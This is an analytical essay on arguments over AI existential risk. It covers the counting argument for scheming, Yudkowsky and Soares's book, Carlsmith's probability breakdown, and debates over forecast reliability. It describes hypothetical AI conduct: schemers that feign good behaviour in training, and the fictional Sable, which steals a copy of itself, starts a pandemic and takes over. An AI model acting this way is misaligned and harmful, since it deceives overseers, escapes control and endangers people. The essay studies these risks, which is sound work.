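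The best reply is to supply the missing probabilities. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and others defend a corrected argument that favors simple programs. Suppose a network is like a computer file of 1,000 bits. A program that needs only 100 of them leaves 900 free, so 2^900 different files run it. One that needs 600 bits leaves 400 free, so only 2^400 files run it. If each file is equally likely, the shorter program is far more likely to be the one that runs. The rule for addition is much shorter than a long table of memorized answers, so the corrected argument rightly predicts that networks will generalize.

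Defenders say the same weighting still favors schemers, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". Every schemer also gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, so the training examples can't separate good goals from bad ones.

This is a real linking premise, and the comparison with memorization doesn't apply to it. But it is an empirical claim about training, and its defenders haven't shown that real training weights goals this way. Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to settle the matter. Carlsmith adds that scheming takes extra work, because the system has to work out that doing well in training serves its own goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. In a deliberately rough calculation, he estimates that this reasoning could use 0.1% of a system's computation, while a simpler goal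 would save at most 0.0001% of its parameters.

Even an enormous numerical advantage can be easy to overcome. Carlsmith points out that if schemer-like goals outnumbered other goals by 2^100 to one, 100 training steps that each eliminated half of the remaining schemer-like goals would make the two equal in number. Counting goals doesn't establish whether training selects against schemers in this way.

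So the counting argument is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it can't show by itself that scheming is probable. The 2026 post's author reached a similar view in the comments, granting that such arguments give some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers really train AI. Critics, in turn, can't establish that scheming is improbable just by refuting the counting argument. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, against Carlsmith's rough 25% for AI systems that have goals and understand their situation. Belrose and Pope do give some positive reasons, though only briefly, such as that networks tend to learn functions that change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly.

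### "Everyone dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Yudkowsky has told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Because they claim that this will happen, their linking premises have to be very strong.

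Several reviewers think they are not. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments", and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares neither set out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. Kraus responds in more detail to the book's three-chapter story about Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus argues that each of these successes could happen but none is guaranteed. Tighter security at AI companies or biology labs might stop Sable.

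Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Sable's story was not a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, the book's online supplement, they agree that any detailed path soon becomes improbable as its choices add up. But they argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, because many routes may lead to the same place. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

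This is a good answer to the complaint about Sable. Suppose a story has ten turning points, each with two equally likely branches. Any single path has a 1 in 1,024 chance, but if all the paths end in extinction, extinction is certain. The answer stops working if humanity can escape along the way. If each turning point also gives humanity an independent 10% chance of escaping for good, it escapes about 65% of the time. For extinction to be 99% likely, the chance of escape at each turning point would have to be only about 0.1%.

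We know why a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose and why the ice cube will almost certainly melt. The organizers draw the numbers so that every combination is equally likely, and physicists can explain why nearly all arrangements of the molecules lead to melted ice. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, they argue, training could produce an AI that wants something different from what its makers rewarded. Kraus replies that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes.

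Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty seems to need another premise, that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. They say that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. That follows more easily if there is a sudden jump, because earlier systems would then teach researchers little about later ones. If progress is continuous, researchers can learn from their mistakes. Collier finds almost no argument in their book for a sudden jump. Yudkowsky has responded that his case doesn't depend on one, but Collier doesn't accept this.

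Even The Argument's sympathetic review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". The reviewer agrees that a superintelligence could kill everyone and that building one now would be reckless. But Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the assumption that nobody can build one soon without giving it long-term goals. The reviewer also finished the book still unsure whether it is impossible to shape what an AI wants.

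The critics' claims about what might happen need weighing too. The possibility that security stops Sable doesn't refute a 99% chance of extinction, which already allows a 1% chance of survival. The objection has force only if the ways of avoiding extinction are reasonably likely. Kraus's best candidate is that developers could use AI systems to help make their successors safe, and he claims only that this is hard to rule out. That is a reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but not to expect safety, and Kraus agrees that it is too early for skeptics to declare victory.

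### From "it might be fine" to "it will be fine"

Some skeptics go further and treat uncertainty as reassuring. The blogger Scott Alexander named this mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. This is an appeal to probability because it treats a good outcome that could happen as one that will. Alexander says people had reasoned the same way for years about when advanced AI would arrive, treating "nobody knows when" as "not soon". Then AI progressed faster than most of them expected.

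Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen's March 2023 post made a more careful argument than the fallacy. He argued that nobody can foresee the results of a change as large as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He therefore considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other particular future, and thought that people who argue themselves into expecting it have fallen for an illusion of predictability. He also thought the United States could not realistically stop, because rivals such as China would carry on, and he concluded that society should go ahead.

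Cowen is right that any detailed forecast is probably wrong, but many different futures would count as "AI causes a catastrophe", and many would count as "things turn out well". If we list extinction beside ninety-nine pleasant futures, it looks like a 1% risk. If we divide the possibilities into "humans stay in control" and "humans lose control", the danger looks like 50%. Neither figure means anything without a reason for dividing the possibilities that way. Belrose and Pope raise the same objection to counting goals.

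If the future is as unpredictable as Cowen says, that undermines confident optimism as much as confident pessimism. His point about rivals may still be a good reason to go ahead, but it concerns the downside of stopping. Weighing that downside against the danger of going ahead requires some estimate of how likely the danger is.

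## Explicit probabilities as the reply, and whether the numbers can be trusted

Many people who worry about AI give an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who says there is a 5% chance isn't claiming that catastrophe will happen, or even that it probably will. The accusation of sliding from "can" to "will" therefore doesn't apply, though critics can still ask how the person arrived at 5%.

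### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is probably the best-known attempt to show the steps behind a probability estimate. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity without anyone intending it. The systems he considers beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. He splits the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

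| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
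| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives reasons why most of these numbers could be higher or lower. On the third premise, he expects trouble because developers reward behavior they can measure and don't directly control or understand a system's objectives. But he also thinks that training strongly against power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale is far less severe than losing control of the world.

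Some of the probabilities are better supported than others. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise, but lowering its probability to 70% would only reduce the total to 3.8%. The 65% for the first premise looks low after the progress of the past five years, and treating that premise as certain would raise the total to about 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises modestly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the total. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. He also worried more generally that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go".

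### Other estimates

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar figure but shows less of his working. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he defends the claim that a superintelligence could pursue a goal that is disastrous for humans. He considers whether objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and obey might prevent this. He doubts it but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without eliminating it. He concludes that superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk.

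By itself that conclusion is very weak, since "possible" already means roughly that the probability is above zero. Häggström addresses this in a footnote, where he says that he doesn't mean "very small" and isn't making an argument like Pascal's Wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. He instead puts the risk over the next 100 years close to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020), which is high enough to take seriously without infinite stakes. But Häggström gives his reasons for that number in a separate book of his, and in the paper he argues only that the probability isn't zero.

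In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who distrust all these figures, consider the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate forecasting exercise (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). In the tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

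Carlsmith's number isn't directly comparable with these. His covers futures in which people survive but have lost all power, and it stops at 2070.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Read literally, this is a greater than 10% chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the same chance that it will. Hubinger probably meant the stronger claim, but adding a number doesn't remove the ambiguity of "could".

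Others used only words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One person might call a 2% risk meaningful, while another might use the word only for 30% or more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers that is similarly limited as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. More than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, but people could agree on that whether they put the risk at 3% or 60%.

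### No reference class and no theory

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think many people forget to ask for it when the subject is AI. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

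Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a theory of those that is this reliable.

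That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses. They point to the spread in the tournament, where an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster at the 25th. They also read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

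A good track record could make up for missing reasons, just as people trust weather forecasts without understanding the models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with an example of two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters earn the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G.

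The number is so large because G's mistake barely affects the average score. If G's minimum is ε (here 0.01), the forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and the average difference in score on those events is proportional to ε, so the overall difference is proportional to ε². The effect of luck on the average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N forecasts. To make that effect smaller than the difference, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, N has to be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

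This is correct but somewhat misleading. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Looking only at the events to which G gave 1% would be quicker still. If these were really one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of 300 would happen, whereas at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing none is only about 5%. So people can detect exaggerated fears of rare events when they have hundreds of comparable cases. They have none for extinction from AI, so this objection too depends mostly on the missing reference class.

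Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for expecting underestimates less persuasive, but they mostly set those reasons aside, because they think anyone who wants governments to restrict AI has to justify the numbers behind the request.

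Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think governments can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs. For extinction, they want policies that would help across a range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

### Why give a number at all

People who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. "Negligible" is also an estimate, just a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a probability judgment in an area where they consider such judgments unreliable. A reader who commented on their essay asked whether uncertainty applies in both directions, and suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

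Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends probabilities for one-off events more generally. His simplest argument is that they are clearer than words. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A space agency might also plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both.

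Alexander also denies that people who give a precise probability are claiming precise knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a biased coin has the same chance for someone who doesn't know which side it favors. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone can ask how much evidence supports it.

People can still disagree about whether a stated probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would use that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But her number revealed this disagreement, which the label alone would have hidden.

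Alexander's other main argument is that some people are demonstrably good at estimating probabilities. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events like a presidential impeachment a 17% chance, they happen about 17% of the time. Forecasters can also do well on events with few close precedents. On the website Metaculus, their combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence that people can put useful numbers on unusual events, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for extinction, because skill at forecasting politics may not carry over and superforecasters have badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

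On AI itself, Alexander says that someone who knew nothing should put the chance of destruction at 50%. This is the principle of indifference again, but he doesn't rest his view on it. He says people know quite a lot, for instance that almost no technology destroys the world, but that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate is 20% by 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They disagree with him about whether a tentative estimate is good enough to justify costly laws. A government relies on some view of the risk whatever it does, including when it does nothing. But it can reasonably demand better support for a policy that makes sense if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1% than for one that makes sense in both cases.

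Another of their readers pointed out that a risk estimate may already assume that people will act. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, and if they were expected to succeed, the estimated chance of a collision might be close to zero. It would be absurd to conclude that deflecting it was unnecessary. Similarly, someone who puts the risk from AI at 3% because they expect developers to be careful can't use that estimate as a reason for developers not to be careful.

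### What multiplication does to the answer

The way a forecaster splits up a claim can change the total, even with good reasons for each step. Nate Soares makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose middling probabilities. If each is about 50%, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from this habit. Soares's own probabilities multiply to about 69% for the six premises and 77% for a three-premise version.

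Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. But people don't adjust their estimates enough as they imagine each step coming true. Suppose controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and a disaster requires three failures. If control is hard, each failure has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before we know which, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard. Given that evidence, the second failure has an 82% chance, and after two failures the third has an 89% chance, so the chance of all three is about 36%.

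Carlsmith accepts that this can happen and, in his replies to Soares, says he was thinking of revising his fifth premise for this reason. But he adds that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, *should* be tiny. When he repeated his calculation with three premises, he again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

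Splitting survival into several conditions that must all hold can also raise the estimated risk. Soares describes someone who thinks that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. Max Harms, who works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, splits survival into surviving each of the next 100 years. If 99% feels like a modest guess for each year, the chance of disaster is 63%.

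Harms was replying to a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had criticized the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger listed five ways to avoid disaster and gave the chance of each if the earlier ones failed:

- nobody ever builds a superintelligence that acts on goals of its own (10%);
- ordinary training makes it safe (70%);
- better methods make it safe (70%);
- people catch dangerous systems in time and shut them down (60%);
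- a superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger considers even this an outrageous risk, and adds about 8% for disasters in which people misuse AI.

The estimate's weak point is whether the later probabilities fully account for the earlier failures. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods may also be less likely to work. Lowering their chance of working from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, triples the total to 7.8%. The blogger says he did account for the earlier failures, but nobody can check this from the numbers alone.

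A health economist who writes as Froolow argues that the usual calculation exaggerates the risk. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow asked 42 people for their probabilities at each stage of a model based on Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Froolow then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each stage and multiply them, 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. About 5% of the results were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results, a kind of average that gives very low values a lot of influence.

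Froolow is right that the uncertainty matters, but 1.6% is the wrong number for someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. The chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average of the two, about 25%, while the geometric mean is only 2.2%. In Froolow's simulation, the ordinary average is also far above 1.6%. The geometric mean would also be zero if even one of the 5,000 results were zero, which Froolow avoided by changing every answer of 0% to 1%.

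Froolow found that opinions about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI accounted for much of the difference between the high-risk and low-risk results. This suggests that research on that question would be more useful than another average of people's answers.

### When a number rests only on possibility

Suppose someone knows only that each of Carlsmith's six premises could be true, and assigns each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which reflects only the number of premises, though it looks like a cautious estimate. The person hasn't claimed that anything will happen, but has still based every probability only on the fact that the premise could be true.

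People make this mistake even with better information in front of them. Participants in the sea-level study overestimated a "possible" rise while looking at a chart of the true frequencies. Nobody can draw such a chart for AI, so nobody could detect a similar error there.

The reasons behind a number are more informative than the number, but people often leave them out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI in a large set of podcast interviews. Speakers who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yet across all topics, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and these are often the premises an argument needs to get from "possible" to "likely".
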